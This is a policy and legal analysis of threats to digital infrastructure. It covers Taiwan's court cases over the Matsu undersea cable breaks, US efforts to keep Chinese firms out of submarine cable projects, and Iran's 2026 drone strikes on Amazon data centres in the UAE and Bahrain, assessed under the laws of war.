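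The judges found that Wang had "indirect intent", meaning that he foresaw a loose anchor could break the cable and accepted the risk. This greatly affected his sentence, because Taiwanese law punishes an intentional break with one to seven years in prison and a careless one with at most six months. In law he damaged the cable intentionally, as news reports said, but the court did not find that he had set out to cut it or that anyone had told him to. The penalty rises to three to ten years if the offender meant to endanger national security or social stability. Prosecutors did not charge Wang under that clause, so the judges did not have to decide whether he was part of a Chinese campaign.

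Wang appealed in 2025 and lost. In March 2026 the Tainan court ordered him in a civil judgment to pay Chunghwa Telecom about NT$18.2 million plus interest, or roughly $570,000 according to The Maritime Executive's *Taiwan Orders Jailed Chinese Captain to Pay $560,000 for Damages to Cable* (2026). Taiwan had already deported the other seven crew members because prosecutors had too little evidence to charge them. Wang said he didn't know who owned the ship and had dealt with his boss only by satellite phone. Prosecutors could not trace the real owner.

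Taiwanese officials have not agreed on whether Taiwan could prosecute if a ship broke a cable outside its territorial sea. The communications regulator argues that Taiwan could, because the harm occurs on its territory. The Finnish appeal court later reasoned similarly in the *Eagle S* case. An article in the Supreme Prosecutors Office's journal was more cautious, and the Control Yuan urged the government to settle its approach before the next case.

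Later cases inside the territorial sea have had milder outcomes. In October 2025 a Chinese fishing boat's nets caught on an abandoned anchor, which damaged a Matsu cable. The captain admitted guilt, and the court gave him a three-month sentence that he could convert into a fine. He paid about $2,850 to the court and $7,900 to Chunghwa Telecom, and Taiwan deported him in January 2026 (The Maritime Executive's *Taiwan Fines and Deports Fishing Boat Captain Who Damaged Subsea Cables* (2026)).

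In March 2026 another Matsu cable partly broke on the day a Chinese barge began salvaging a stranded fishing boat nearby, but the connection stayed in service. The salvage company had marked the cables in its plans. Prosecutors dropped the case against the barge's captain in July for lack of evidence, according to Focus Taiwan's *Chinese barge captain not prosecuted over Dongyin subsea cable damage* (2026).

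### New laws, blacklists and backup links

The Tainan court could not confiscate the *Hong Tai 58*'s communications equipment, because Wang did not own the ship and the telecommunications law had no confiscation rule. In December 2025 the legislature amended seven laws, and the changes took effect in January 2026. Courts can now confiscate ships used to damage cables, so a hidden owner can lose the ship even if only the captain stands trial. Ships must keep their position transmitters on and accurate, and the port authorities can seize vessels with false identities. The laws also cover undersea power cables and gas and water pipelines.

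Taiwan's coast guard named 52 suspicious Chinese-owned ships in January 2025, according to TRT World's *Taiwan detains Chinese-crewed ship suspected in subsea cable severing*. By March the list had grown to 96. Officials sort the ships into four levels of threat, and the coast guard inspects those in the highest level at sea. Port officers also inspect ships from five registries with poor safety records, including those of Togo and Cameroon, on their first visit and then every two months. The Control Yuan found that such ships were calling at Taiwanese ports much less often.

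A blacklist works less well against a ship that changes its name. The *Hong Tai 58* had "Hong Tai 168" painted on its hull, and cheap transmitters let a crew broadcast several identities. Chunghwa Telecom's warning system, running since 2021, reacts to so many ships that staff cannot easily pick out the dangerous ones. The Control Yuan found that the company and the coast guard disagreed about how many warnings had passed between them from July to September 2025.

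Backup links have improved more clearly. In January 2024 Chunghwa Telecom expanded the microwave link to Matsu to 12.6 gigabits per second, which the ministry says is enough to carry all the islands' traffic. The government has also installed 770 satellite terminals, mainly to keep its own chain of command working in an emergency. It is subsidising new Chunghwa Telecom cables to Matsu and Penghu and between Penghu and Kinmen, all due in 2026, and the ministry pays companies more the faster they repair a break. Three more international cables should follow in 2028 and 2029. Tong wants planners to test whether these arrangements can support the services people need, since Matsu's residents had a signal in 2023 but could do little with it.

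### Beijing's account

China denies sabotaging Taiwan's cables. In February 2025 a foreign ministry spokesperson said he was not aware of the *Hong Tai 58* incident and that it was not a diplomatic matter. The latter statement reflects Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese investigation had found that Taiwanese smugglers controlled the ship. In *Cutting the Line*, Collins (2026) links to that report but argues that China uses cable damage to put pressure on Taiwan while making the damage look accidental.

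The Taiwanese court record does not rule out the smuggling explanation. The *Hong Tai 58* spent weeks in the strait without cargo, waiting for instructions from an owner its captain could not name, and changed its name to get into port. The judges thought this made no sense for an ordinary cargo business, though it could make sense for a smuggler or a saboteur. But Beijing has an obvious interest in blaming Taiwanese criminals, and a captain working for smugglers could still have dragged an anchor over a cable without caring what happened to it.

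### Is there a campaign?

In the ministry's records of faults within 24 nautical miles of the coast, 2025 is not an unusual year.

| Cause | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's anchor | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fishing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unidentified outside force | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sand dredging or planned works | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wear or earthquake | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 7 | 7 |

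The average for 2022 to 2024 was nine faults a year, so there were fewer than usual in the year when officials were most alarmed. Focus Taiwan's *FOC ship illegal anchoring most common cause of near-shore cable damage* (2026) calls the category in the third row "suspected intentional damage", but the ministry uses it when a repair crew finds clear damage and no fishing gear or proof of an anchor. Of the three anchor cases in 2025, one involved the *Shunxin 39* and another the *Hong Tai 58*, and the ministry suspects a Taiwanese fishing boat in the third.

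The Control Yuan concluded that breaks were becoming more frequent, citing 36 cases of damage to domestic cables from 2019 to 2023, 12 of them in 2023. But its figures end in 2023, the peak year. Farther out to sea, earthquakes were the largest cause of faults in 2025, accounting for 11 of 25. An earthquake that December set off undersea landslides that damaged six international cables, far more than any ship did that year.

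These figures make a large campaign of cable cutting unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. If faults occur independently at a rate of about nine a year, the annual total will often vary by three in either direction by chance, so two or three deliberate cuts would not stand out. That many might be enough for a state that wanted to test Taiwan's response.

Those who think the cuts are part of a campaign rely on other evidence. *Jason Hsu Testimony* (Hsu, 2026), a former Taiwanese legislator's statement to an American congressional commission, places cable sabotage within a wider Chinese strategy of pressure short of war. The commission has warned that China is developing tools that can cut armoured cables 13,000 feet down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congressional report details China's new deep-sea cable cutter*. In August 2026 a Chinese research ship lingered above a cable that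 links Taiwan, the Philippines and the United States (TechRadar's *Chinese vessel returns to spotlight after appearing above Taiwan internet cable*).

This is reasonable evidence that China is preparing to cut cables in a war, but it does little to show who sent an old freighter to anchor in 18 metres of water. The strongest evidence that the ships in the 2025 cases acted on orders is the effort their owners made to hide, but smugglers and sanctions evaders hide in the same ways.

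### Courts, spare capacity and warships

On the day it detained the *Hong Tai 58*, the coast guard said it was handling the case on national security principles and had not ruled out a Chinese operation. The digital ministry later called the cables a "digital lifeline". Officials wanted to protect Taiwan's ability to govern itself and stay in touch with the world, and they presented Chinese-controlled ships as the threat. The legislature accepted enough of this argument to amend seven laws, although the opposition parties, which favour closer ties with Beijing, held the majority.

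The judges, like those in the *Fitburg* case, could convict a captain without deciding whether a foreign government was behind him. Criminal law let Taiwan act on a security fear through ordinary procedure, with a defence, an appeal and the possibility of losing, as in the barge case. Spare capacity is an even more ordinary measure, since a microwave link helps as much after an earthquake as after sabotage.

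NATO sent warships to protect cables in the Baltic, while Taiwan has given the job at sea to its coast guard, a civilian agency that also handles smuggling and rescues and complains of being overstretched. Naval patrols would move the issue further outside ordinary government, because they treat a merchant ship as part of a military contest before anyone has proved wrongdoing. They would also be more dangerous around Taiwan than in the Baltic. Some of the Matsu islands are less than 30 nautical miles from the Chinese mainland, and Beijing could respond to a Taiwanese warship by sending its own, as Russia sent a fighter jet when Estonia tried to stop the *Jaguar*.

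Neither trials nor microwave links would help much if China cut most of the international cables at once. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) treats that possibility, along with a blockade, as a problem for extended deterrence, the American effort to discourage attacks on a partner. Taiwan's most important audience would then be the United States, which it would be asking to risk a confrontation with China over cables.

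## The exclusion of Chinese companies from cable projects

Since 2020 American officials have worried about Chinese involvement in cables as well as cable breaks. They fear that a Chinese owner or supplier could copy a cable's traffic or cut the service in a crisis. They have kept Chinese companies out of cables that land in the United States, and out of some that are far from it.

### How a cable gets built and where a government can object

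A large cable costs several hundred million dollars. Telecoms carriers and technology companies either build one alone or form a consortium to share the cost, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Subsea Cables and US National Security*. The owners choose a contractor, obtain permits for the route and land the cable at each end under local law. They then use the capacity themselves or sell it, often by granting a long-term right to part of it, called an indefeasible right of use.

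Submarine line terminal equipment on shore connects the cable to the land network. Whoever runs this equipment handles the traffic directly, so it is an obvious place to copy or interrupt data.

A government can intervene at any of these stages by lending money to one contractor, threatening another with sanctions, withholding a route permit or refusing a landing. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, licenses landings. It takes security advice from Team Telecom, a committee led by the Justice Department that Trump set up by executive order in April 2020. The US government can therefore block a cable to California on its own, but to influence one between Singapore and France, it has to persuade or pressure the companies involved.

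### The Pacific Light Cable Network

Google and Facebook (now Meta) planned a submarine cable with a Hong Kong company, Pacific Light Data, to connect the United States with Hong Kong, Taiwan and the Philippines. It would have been the first direct link between the United States and Hong Kong. Pacific Light Data controlled four of the six fibre pairs and would have managed the Hong Kong landing station, according to Quartz's *Google Facebook internet cable caught in US China tensions*. Its parent, Dr. Peng Group, was China's fourth-largest telecoms provider.

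In June 2020 Team Telecom advised the FCC to refuse the Hong Kong connection. According to the Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Deny Pacific Light Cable Network*, the committee believed that Beijing was trying to acquire the personal data of millions of Americans and could use its intelligence laws to get it. The committee also cited Dr. Peng Group's relationship with Chinese security services. Its other objection, which would have applied even if Google had owned the whole cable, was that a fast link to Hong Kong would attract American traffic bound for the rest of Asia and route it through Chinese territory.

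The Hong Kong government complained that the recommendation harmed American investors as well as the city's telecoms links (The Star's *Hong Kong govt disappointed with US cable recommendation* (2020)). In August Google and Meta told the FCC that the fear of interception was "unsupported and speculative". The FCC was not persuaded, and the companies' subsidiaries submitted new applications that left out Hong Kong.

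The FCC (2022) granted that licence after both companies had signed security agreements. According to the Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable*, they agreed to assess the risks to sensitive data every year and restrict Pacific Light Data's access to information and equipment. They also agreed to look for more connection points in countries such as Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam.

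The finished section to Hong Kong, hundreds of miles long, lies abandoned on the seabed, according to a Reuters investigation that the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo published in 2023. Devin DeBacker, a Justice Department official on Team Telecom, told Reuters that the committee had played a key role in cancelling four cables between the United States and Hong Kong. Amazon, Meta and China Mobile had almost finished laying another of the four. China Mobile left the project, and the cable now has a new name and a route from California to the Philippines.

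### SEA-ME-WE 6

SEA-ME-WE 6 runs for 19,200 kilometres between Singapore and France and lands in neither the United States nor China. Its consortium had more than a dozen members, including three Chinese state carriers, Microsoft, France's Orange and India's Bharti Airtel. HMN Tech, which belonged to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei until 2020, bid about $500 million, and the American firm SubCom bid about $750 million. In mid-2020 the members agreed verbally on HMN Tech, with SubCom as the backup. Large subsidies were part of the reason, according to The London Weekly's *The battle for internet cables*.

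SubCom obtained loans from the US Export-Import Bank to support its bid, and American embassies lobbied the consortium's members. Ambassadors in at least six countries wrote to local carriers. In one letter, which Reuters saw, the ambassador called choosing SubCom "an important opportunity to enhance commercial and security cooperation". The US Trade and Development Agency offered five carriers $3.8 million in training grants if they chose SubCom. Telecom Egypt and a Bharti Airtel subsidiary got $1 million each, and carriers in Djibouti, Sri Lanka and the Maldives got $600,000 each.

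The grants were far smaller than the difference in price, and warnings about sanctions probably had more effect. American diplomats told executives in at least five countries that Washington might soon impose sanctions on HMN Tech. Sanctions would prevent American technology companies, the most likely big customers, from using the cable. One official gave an Asian executive a spreadsheet showing that the cable would be almost worthless. "They said we'd go bankrupt," the executive told Reuters, calling it "a persuasive argument."

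In February 2021 SubCom cut its price to about $600 million and HMN Tech offered $475 million. Microsoft, Orange and Singapore's Singtel argued that SubCom was the better deal once the members allowed for the risk of sanctions, which the US government had warned of and could itself impose. If sanctions would have wiped out a $475 million investment, a chance of roughly 26% would have made the expected loss equal to the $125 million saved by choosing HMN Tech (125 ÷ 475). If the cable was worth more than it cost to build, a lower risk would have justified paying extra for SubCom.

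Washington imposed the sanctions in December 2021, saying that HMN Tech meant to acquire American technology to help modernise China's armed forces. By then the consortium had voted for SubCom or was about to, and SubCom announced the contract in February 2022. China Telecom and China Mobile, which were to own a combined 20%, left because Beijing would not let them take part if SubCom built the cable. China Unicom stayed. The two carriers that left can still lease capacity on the cable, according to Light Reading's *US hardball drove Chinese vendor from huge cable project*. The American campaign therefore changed who built the cable but did not stop Chinese carriers from using it.

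The cable now serves Pakistan, according to Dawn's *New internet cable lands in Pakistan, to boost connectivity*. But TeleGeography's *Navigating Hostile Waters* lists it among several systems whose owners have put completion on hold because of the danger in the Red Sea.

IEEE ComSoc's *Geopolitical tensions arise in Asia over subsea fiber optic cable projects* (2023) counts at least six private cable deals in the Asia-Pacific over four years in which the US government kept HMN Tech out or stopped a direct link to Chinese territory. American pressure also removed HMN Tech from a cable for Nauru, Kiribati and the Federated States of Micronesia, which the United States, Australia and Japan then agreed to fund. HMN Tech had supplied 18% of the cable length that came into service in the four years to 2023, but had contracts for only 7% of the length then in development. China planned its own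 $500 million network, according to KSL's *Armed with bandwidth*.

### American licence rules since 2025

The FCC turned the approach it had taken to Hong Kong into general rules in August 2025. Under its *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), the FCC presumes that it will refuse any applicant that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct. The adversaries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The same presumption applies to companies that have lost an FCC approval on security grounds, companies on the FCC's "Covered List" of suppliers it considers a security risk, and new cables that would land in an adversary country.

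A 10% stake can count as foreign ownership, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Locks Down Undersea Internet Cables Against Global Threats*. An applicant seeking to land a cable in an adversary country needs "clear and convincing evidence" to overcome the presumption against approval. In 2020 Team Telecom had to explain why a link to Hong Kong was dangerous, but an applicant would now have to show that it was safe.

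The 2025 rules also stop cable owners from making new capacity deals that would let an adversary-controlled company install, own or manage terminal equipment on a cable landing in the United States. Applicants must certify that they will not use equipment on the Covered List. Baldock notes in *FCC clamps down on foreign adversaries in subsea cable rules* that the ban does not cover equipment used entirely outside American jurisdiction, so it would not have applied to SEA-ME-WE 6.

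Existing cables that land in China may keep operating, but their owners must file annual reports. The FCC evidently thinks it can manage the risk from these cables for now, which is hard to reconcile with treating a similar new cable as unacceptable. A possible defence is that shutting down a cable already in use would harm its customers at once, whereas refusing a new one would only deny customers a future benefit.

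In June 2026 the FCC (2026) adopted a second set of rules. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*, they ban the main equipment of a cable system if an adversary-controlled company designed, made or assembled it, and require the owners and operators of terminal equipment to hold licences. They also offer a faster route for applicants that meet ten security standards, who will normally skip Team Telecom's review. These applicants must certify, for example, that no adversary-controlled company holds any stake, even one below 5%, and that the cable will not connect to another cable that lands in an adversary country.

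Trump's July 2025 order on data centres sped up construction by dropping most of Biden's security conditions. The FCC instead offered faster decisions to applicants that met strict security conditions.

### What officials have shown about interception

Neither of the Justice Department's announcements on Pacific Light cites a case of China intercepting data on a cable. DeBacker told Reuters that the risk "has materialized in the past" but would not give examples. A senior State Department official said HMN Tech could have hidden surveillance equipment inside SEA-ME-WE 6 but offered no evidence.

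American officials have published more about Chinese conduct on other parts of the network than on cables. When the FCC revoked China Telecom's authorisation to operate in the United States in 2021, it cited cases in which the company had misrouted international traffic to Chinese servers. China Telecom challenged the decision in court and lost. In December 2024 the American government confirmed that hackers tied to China had broken into at least eight American telecoms companies, in an operation known as Salt Typhoon. This is strong evidence that Beijing wants the data these networks carry, but it also shows that Chinese spies can reach American networks without building or owning a cable.

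The case against Pacific Light was stronger than the case against HMN Tech. A state can easily tap a cable that lands on its territory, as Britain did with the American line that carried Zimmermann's telegram in 1917. Team Telecom therefore needed to show only that China had the motive and the legal power to do so. A company that builds a cable can't tap it after handing it over, unless it has hidden a device inside or still runs or maintains the system. American officials offered no public evidence that HMN Tech had ever hidden such a device.

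### China's objections and its own permits

China's embassy in Washington said in 2022 that the FCC had "abused state power and maliciously attacked Chinese telecom operators" without any factual basis. But two consultants told Reuters that Beijing had itself delayed a licence for Southeast Asia-Japan 2, a cable through the South China Sea in which Meta had invested, because it feared that the Japanese manufacturer, NEC, might insert spying equipment. NEC said it does not do this. China published no proof for its suspicion, and neither did the United States when it suspected a Chinese builder in the case of SEA-ME-WE 6.

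Beijing has slowed other work in the South China Sea, where several countries' claims overlap. Govella writes that companies only need a state's permission to repair a cable in its territorial sea. Because of tensions over the claims, many now also ask before working in an exclusive economic zone, sometimes applying to several governments at once. Waiting for Chinese permits has delayed some repairs by months. In April 2024 a Chinese coast guard ship confronted and circled a Vietnamese naval vessel that was repairing a cable inside Vietnam's zone.

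Chinese officials may value these applications partly because each one implicitly recognises their authority over disputed water. If so, the practice also works against them, because companies have begun to route new cables around the sea. Govella wrote in 2025 that no new international cable was due to connect to China after that year. American policy explains much of this, but slow permits also gave companies a commercial reason to stay away.

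### Whether splitting the network weakens it

*Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?* (2026), a paper in the Balsillie Papers series, argues that governments building separate "trusted" networks are giving up the protection that shared cables provided. When many countries share many routes, operators can reroute traffic after a break, and a saboteur is likely to harm third parties and perhaps itself. Once the networks are separate, an attacker can cut the other side's cables with little harm to its own side. Separate routes also cost more, which leaves less money for spare capacity, especially in poorer regions.

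The paper limits this argument to peacetime and accepts that spying on telecoms networks is a documented risk. Taiwan's experience suggests that shared losses can deter attacks only on cables that the attacker or its friends also use. Matsu's cables carried traffic for Matsu, so breaking them did little harm to anyone else.

Supporters of trusted suppliers reply that the policy can add routes. The Justice Department presented the Pacific Light agreements as a way to diversify connections across the Pacific, because they required Google and Meta to look for landing points in several countries instead of relying on one hub. Australia, India, Japan and the United States had also committed over $140 million to cables in the Pacific by September 2024. Some Pacific islands might otherwise have waited longer for a cable, or bought one from HMN Tech.

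The two sides are partly concerned with different dangers. A link through Hong Kong provides another path when an earthquake or a dragged anchor breaks a cable. It is much less useful in a conflict with China, when Beijing could cut or monitor every cable that lands on its territory at the same time. Accidents cause most breaks, so excluding Hong Kong gives up some everyday protection to reduce the risk in a rare crisis. This is a reasonable trade if a new route replaces the old one, as happened with Pacific Light, but a worse one for a small country that loses a cheap Chinese cable without a replacement.

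### The companies that now pay for cables

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon already use most international cable capacity and are now also the main funders of new cables. Cables used to connect cities, as Govella notes, and a company that wanted a city's customers had to accept the terms of the government there. Many cables now connect data centres, so these companies can avoid a state that they find too controlling. Google and Meta have planned the routes of two cables, Echo and Apricot, to avoid landing in China or crossing parts of the South China Sea.

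AI gives these companies another argument to make to regulators. The FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft of the 2026 rules, calls cables "critical infrastructure for artificial intelligence". It cites an estimate that international bandwidth grew by 24% a year over four years. The estimate covers all traffic, so it doesn't show how much of the growth comes from AI.

The new licensing rules also suit the largest companies. Greenberg Traurig expects them to reward stable ownership and simple corporate structures, and possibly to disadvantage cables with many owners. A company can meet the first of the ten standards by holding a licence granted after November 2020 that is conditional on a security agreement. Google and Meta appear to have one for Pacific Light. The two companies, which called Team Telecom's fears speculative in 2020, may now be among the first to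 skip its review. A consortium that includes a Chinese state carrier, as SEA-ME-WE 6's does, could not skip it.

### Acceptance without agreement

In both cases American security and trade officials made the claim, but to different audiences. Over the Pacific Light cable, they had to convince the FCC, another US agency, that they were protecting Americans' data from the Chinese government. Refusing a licence is an ordinary legal step, though under the 2025 rules much of what the FCC used to weigh case by case is decided in advance.

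For SEA-ME-WE 6, US officials had to win over foreign companies, and the Reuters interviews suggest that these companies gave way mainly because of the threat of sanctions. An executive who believes that sanctions will bankrupt his company may comply without believing that the cable contains a spying device. In securitisation theory, a campaign succeeds only if its audience accepts the security threat as real. By that test, this one may have failed with several of the companies that did what Washington wanted.

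Govella finds the same division between governments. Australia, India, Japan and New Zealand have largely adopted the American view of cables as a security matter. Many governments in Southeast Asia and the Pacific Islands mainly want more connections, whatever the builder's nationality. Some people in the region point out that American law also allows spying on foreigners. A few of these countries now have cables from American-approved suppliers because the United States and its allies offered to pay for them. These countries could choose a different supplier if China made a better offer.

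## Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, at the start of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud business, and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran said it attacked the sites because enemy forces relied on them. Western governments had made a similar claim for years, calling data centres vital to national security.

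### What the drones damaged

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states the same day. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026) dates the strikes on data centres to 2 March, but Amazon had reported the first one a day earlier. According to the technology news site 404 Media, the company said that "objects" had struck a UAE site at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, late afternoon in the Gulf, and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators.

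On 2 March Amazon confirmed that drones were responsible. In a notice reproduced in *Major Service Disruption* (2026), a status page run by its customer Securiti, Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two UAE sites and that another had hit close to the Bahraini one. It said the strikes had damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water from the firefighting had caused further damage. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscaler, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

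It is unclear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahraini site. Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that the drone may have narrowly missed the site or been heading for something else nearby.

Customers lost access to rented computers, stored files and databases, and people in the UAE could not use some banking, payment and food-delivery apps. Securiti, which records people's privacy choices on websites, could reach its UAE database again by 6 March, but Amazon was still restricting its storage service on 17 March. At the end of April, 37 services in the UAE remained disrupted. Amazon had suspended billing there and expected the repairs to take several months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)).

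### Why spare capacity did not save all the data

AWS divides its network into regions, and each region into "availability zones" made up of one or more data centres. Customers can keep copies in several zones of a region so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop their service. In the UAE, Iran's drones disabled two of the three zones at once. The third kept running, but some of its services depended on the other two.

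A calculation with invented numbers shows why zones protect better against accidents than against war. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of a disabling accident in a given year, and accidents in different zones are independent. The chance of losing at least two in the same year is about 0.03% (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). Now suppose the yearly chance of war is 1%, and in a war each zone independently has a 50% chance of being disabled. Half of wars would disable at least two zones, so the yearly chance of losing at least two to war would be 0.5%, about 17 times as high.

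Bahrain fared worse than the UAE. Drone activity disrupted AWS there again in late March, according to W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026), and a second zone failed in April, making the whole region unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles also struck the Bahraini site after the first attack, and that Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed.

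On 15 September Amazon told customers that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to data they had kept only in one UAE zone, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The damage in Bahrain covered several zones, so accounts that describe a loss at two sites understate it. Amazon said the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, calls the loss permanent.

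Amazon began advising its customers in Bahrain to move elsewhere after the first zone failed in March, and most had done so before the second failed in April. Their experience suggests that a few weeks' notice can be enough to save data even when the building can't be protected.

### The strikes on Tehran

American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March in response to Iran's strikes (Moffet and Travers, 2026, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*). The digital rights group SMEX cites civil society reports that one of them had links to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the Iranian force that claimed responsibility for the Gulf attacks. On 11 March a strike hit a data centre linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran, which held salary records for the IRGC and the Iranian army. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* says the strike disrupted soldiers'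 pay, and cites a report that the bank's online service stopped working for a time.

Much less public information exists about the damage in Tehran than about the damage in the Gulf, where Amazon issued regular notices. Moffet and Travers, who study the law of war at Queen's University Belfast, thought they knew too little to say whether the Tehran strikes were lawful. Iran had struck first, but that would not settle the question. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, forbids reprisals against civilian objects, although Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined it.

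### Iran's reasons and its threats

Iranian state television said the IRGC had attacked the sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. According to Hickey and colleagues, Iran also argued that the American military used the data centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Iran has published no evidence for this. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) found no public information on whether the sites were contributing to military operations.

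Analysts have suggested other motives. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* argues that Iran wanted to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defence missiles and imposing economic costs. It also mentions cloud companies' military contracts, including the Pentagon's $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which Amazon shares with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These explanations are plausible and compatible, but they are inferences from Iran's situation, since its orders are not public.

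Iran soon threatened many more sites. Iranian news agencies listed dozens of facilities in the region as "enemy technology infrastructure", including data centres of large American companies. According to Simanjuntak of the Asia Society, the IRGC warned on 31 March that it would treat 18 American companies in the Gulf as "legitimate targets" because it suspected them of helping American intelligence. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, an AI data centre project in which OpenAI is due to take part. The project is on a campus planned to cover ten square miles and use five gigawatts.

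In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the submarine cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Connor Martin reports the warning in *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, a Council on Foreign Relations article prompted by Ukraine's strikes that month on the Russian company Yandex.

Iran has also tried to charge fees for cables that cross the Strait of Hormuz. At its narrowest, the strait lies entirely within Iranian and Omani territorial waters, so Iran has no authority over a cable on the Omani side. A fee would let Iran earn money from its power to deny access, as the United States does with chip exports.

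### When a data centre is a military objective

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets two conditions for treating an object as a military objective. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it. According to Just Security, the definition is universally accepted, so it binds Iran, Israel and the United States as customary law.

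For a commercial data centre, the answer usually depends on how armed forces use it now or will use it later. This table applies Just Security's analysis to typical cases.

| What the site does | Effective contribution? | Definite advantage from destroying it? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs AI for current military operations | Yes | Yes |
| Stores military intelligence that is also backed up elsewhere | Yes | Yes, but a small one |
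| Trained a military AI model in the past, with no present or planned military use | No | No |
| Stores staff records of civilian officials with no military role | No | No |
| Belongs to a company that serves an army from other sites | No | No |

The last row matters most for Iran's case. An Amazon building is a target only if the building itself serves the military, so Amazon's Pentagon contract is not enough on its own. American rules generally require cloud companies to store Pentagon data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorises an exception, so the Gulf sites are unlikely to have held American secrets. They could have helped to run AI for forces in the region, which get faster answers from nearby computers. Armies sometimes use commercial sites in other countries. The Israeli military, for example, reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls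 on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands.

The second row is debatable. UNIDIR and Just Security both hold that backups do not remove the military advantage of destroying a site. But if an army's software switches to another city within seconds, the attacker seems to gain nothing beyond forcing the army to use some of its spare capacity. Just Security accounts for this by giving the strike's military value little weight when the attacker compares it with the civilian harm.

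The Bank Sepah strike is also a difficult case. Soldiers can fight for some time without pay, so payroll records contribute to military action less directly than targeting software does. The United States counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, a broader view than many states accept.

If attackers are unsure whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is contributing to military action, Article 52(3) also requires them to presume that it is not. According to Just Security, an attacker must establish military use before the attack, so it cannot lawfully bomb a building to find out its use. The television statement is strong evidence against Iran if it accurately described the IRGC's reasoning. But a propaganda broadcast is a poor guide to what commanders knew, and according to Just Security, Iran more likely attacked because it believed the sites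 might have a military use.

### Banks and armed forces in the same building

Sites that serve both civilians and soldiers are often called "dual-use", a category that does not exist in international law, as Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*. On the prevailing view, military use makes the whole building a military objective. The proportionality rule still forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

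States disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to the civilian part of the building. Suppose 5 of its 100 server racks serve an air force and 95 serve banks and clinics. In the American and Israeli view, an attacker who cannot hit the five racks separately may leave the other 95 out of the proportionality calculation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count them as civilian damage. If Iran could show that American forces used the Amazon sites, its best defence for destroying the banks' servers would be the American and Israeli view.

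Under either view, attackers must count expected harm to the people inside and to neighbouring civilian buildings, as well as any injury or death they could foresee from the loss of a service such as a hospital's records. They need not count inconvenience, so losing access to a bank account would matter only if it led to physical harm, such as serious hunger. Lawyers disagree on whether disabling a system without physically damaging it counts as harm. Attackers seldom know which services a site hosts, because cloud companies keep that information secure.

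Moffet and Travers take a stricter position. They argue that a drone cannot single out the military servers in a shared building, so attacking the building may be indiscriminate even if armed forces are using it. They add that transport, electricity and desalination plants may rely on the same computers. They differ from Just Security mainly on whether the building is one object or many. Just Security's reading is closer to current state practice, though the practical difference shrinks if an attacker has to take harm to the civilian servers into account, as the ICRC believes.

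Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon and warning civilians where circumstances permit. Just Security suggests that a cyber operation against the military's own servers would sometimes be a feasible alternative to a bomb. A warning could also give customers time to copy their data, though the military could use that time to copy its data too.

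The rules apply to the defending side too. Article 58 requires governments to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible. Moffet and Travers conclude that states must physically separate military data centres from civilian ones, just as they should not build a munitions factory in a residential area. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre, and Amazon makes self-contained modules that the Pentagon can install elsewhere. Where separation is impossible, Just Security suggests at least keeping military work away from sites that hold health or banking data.

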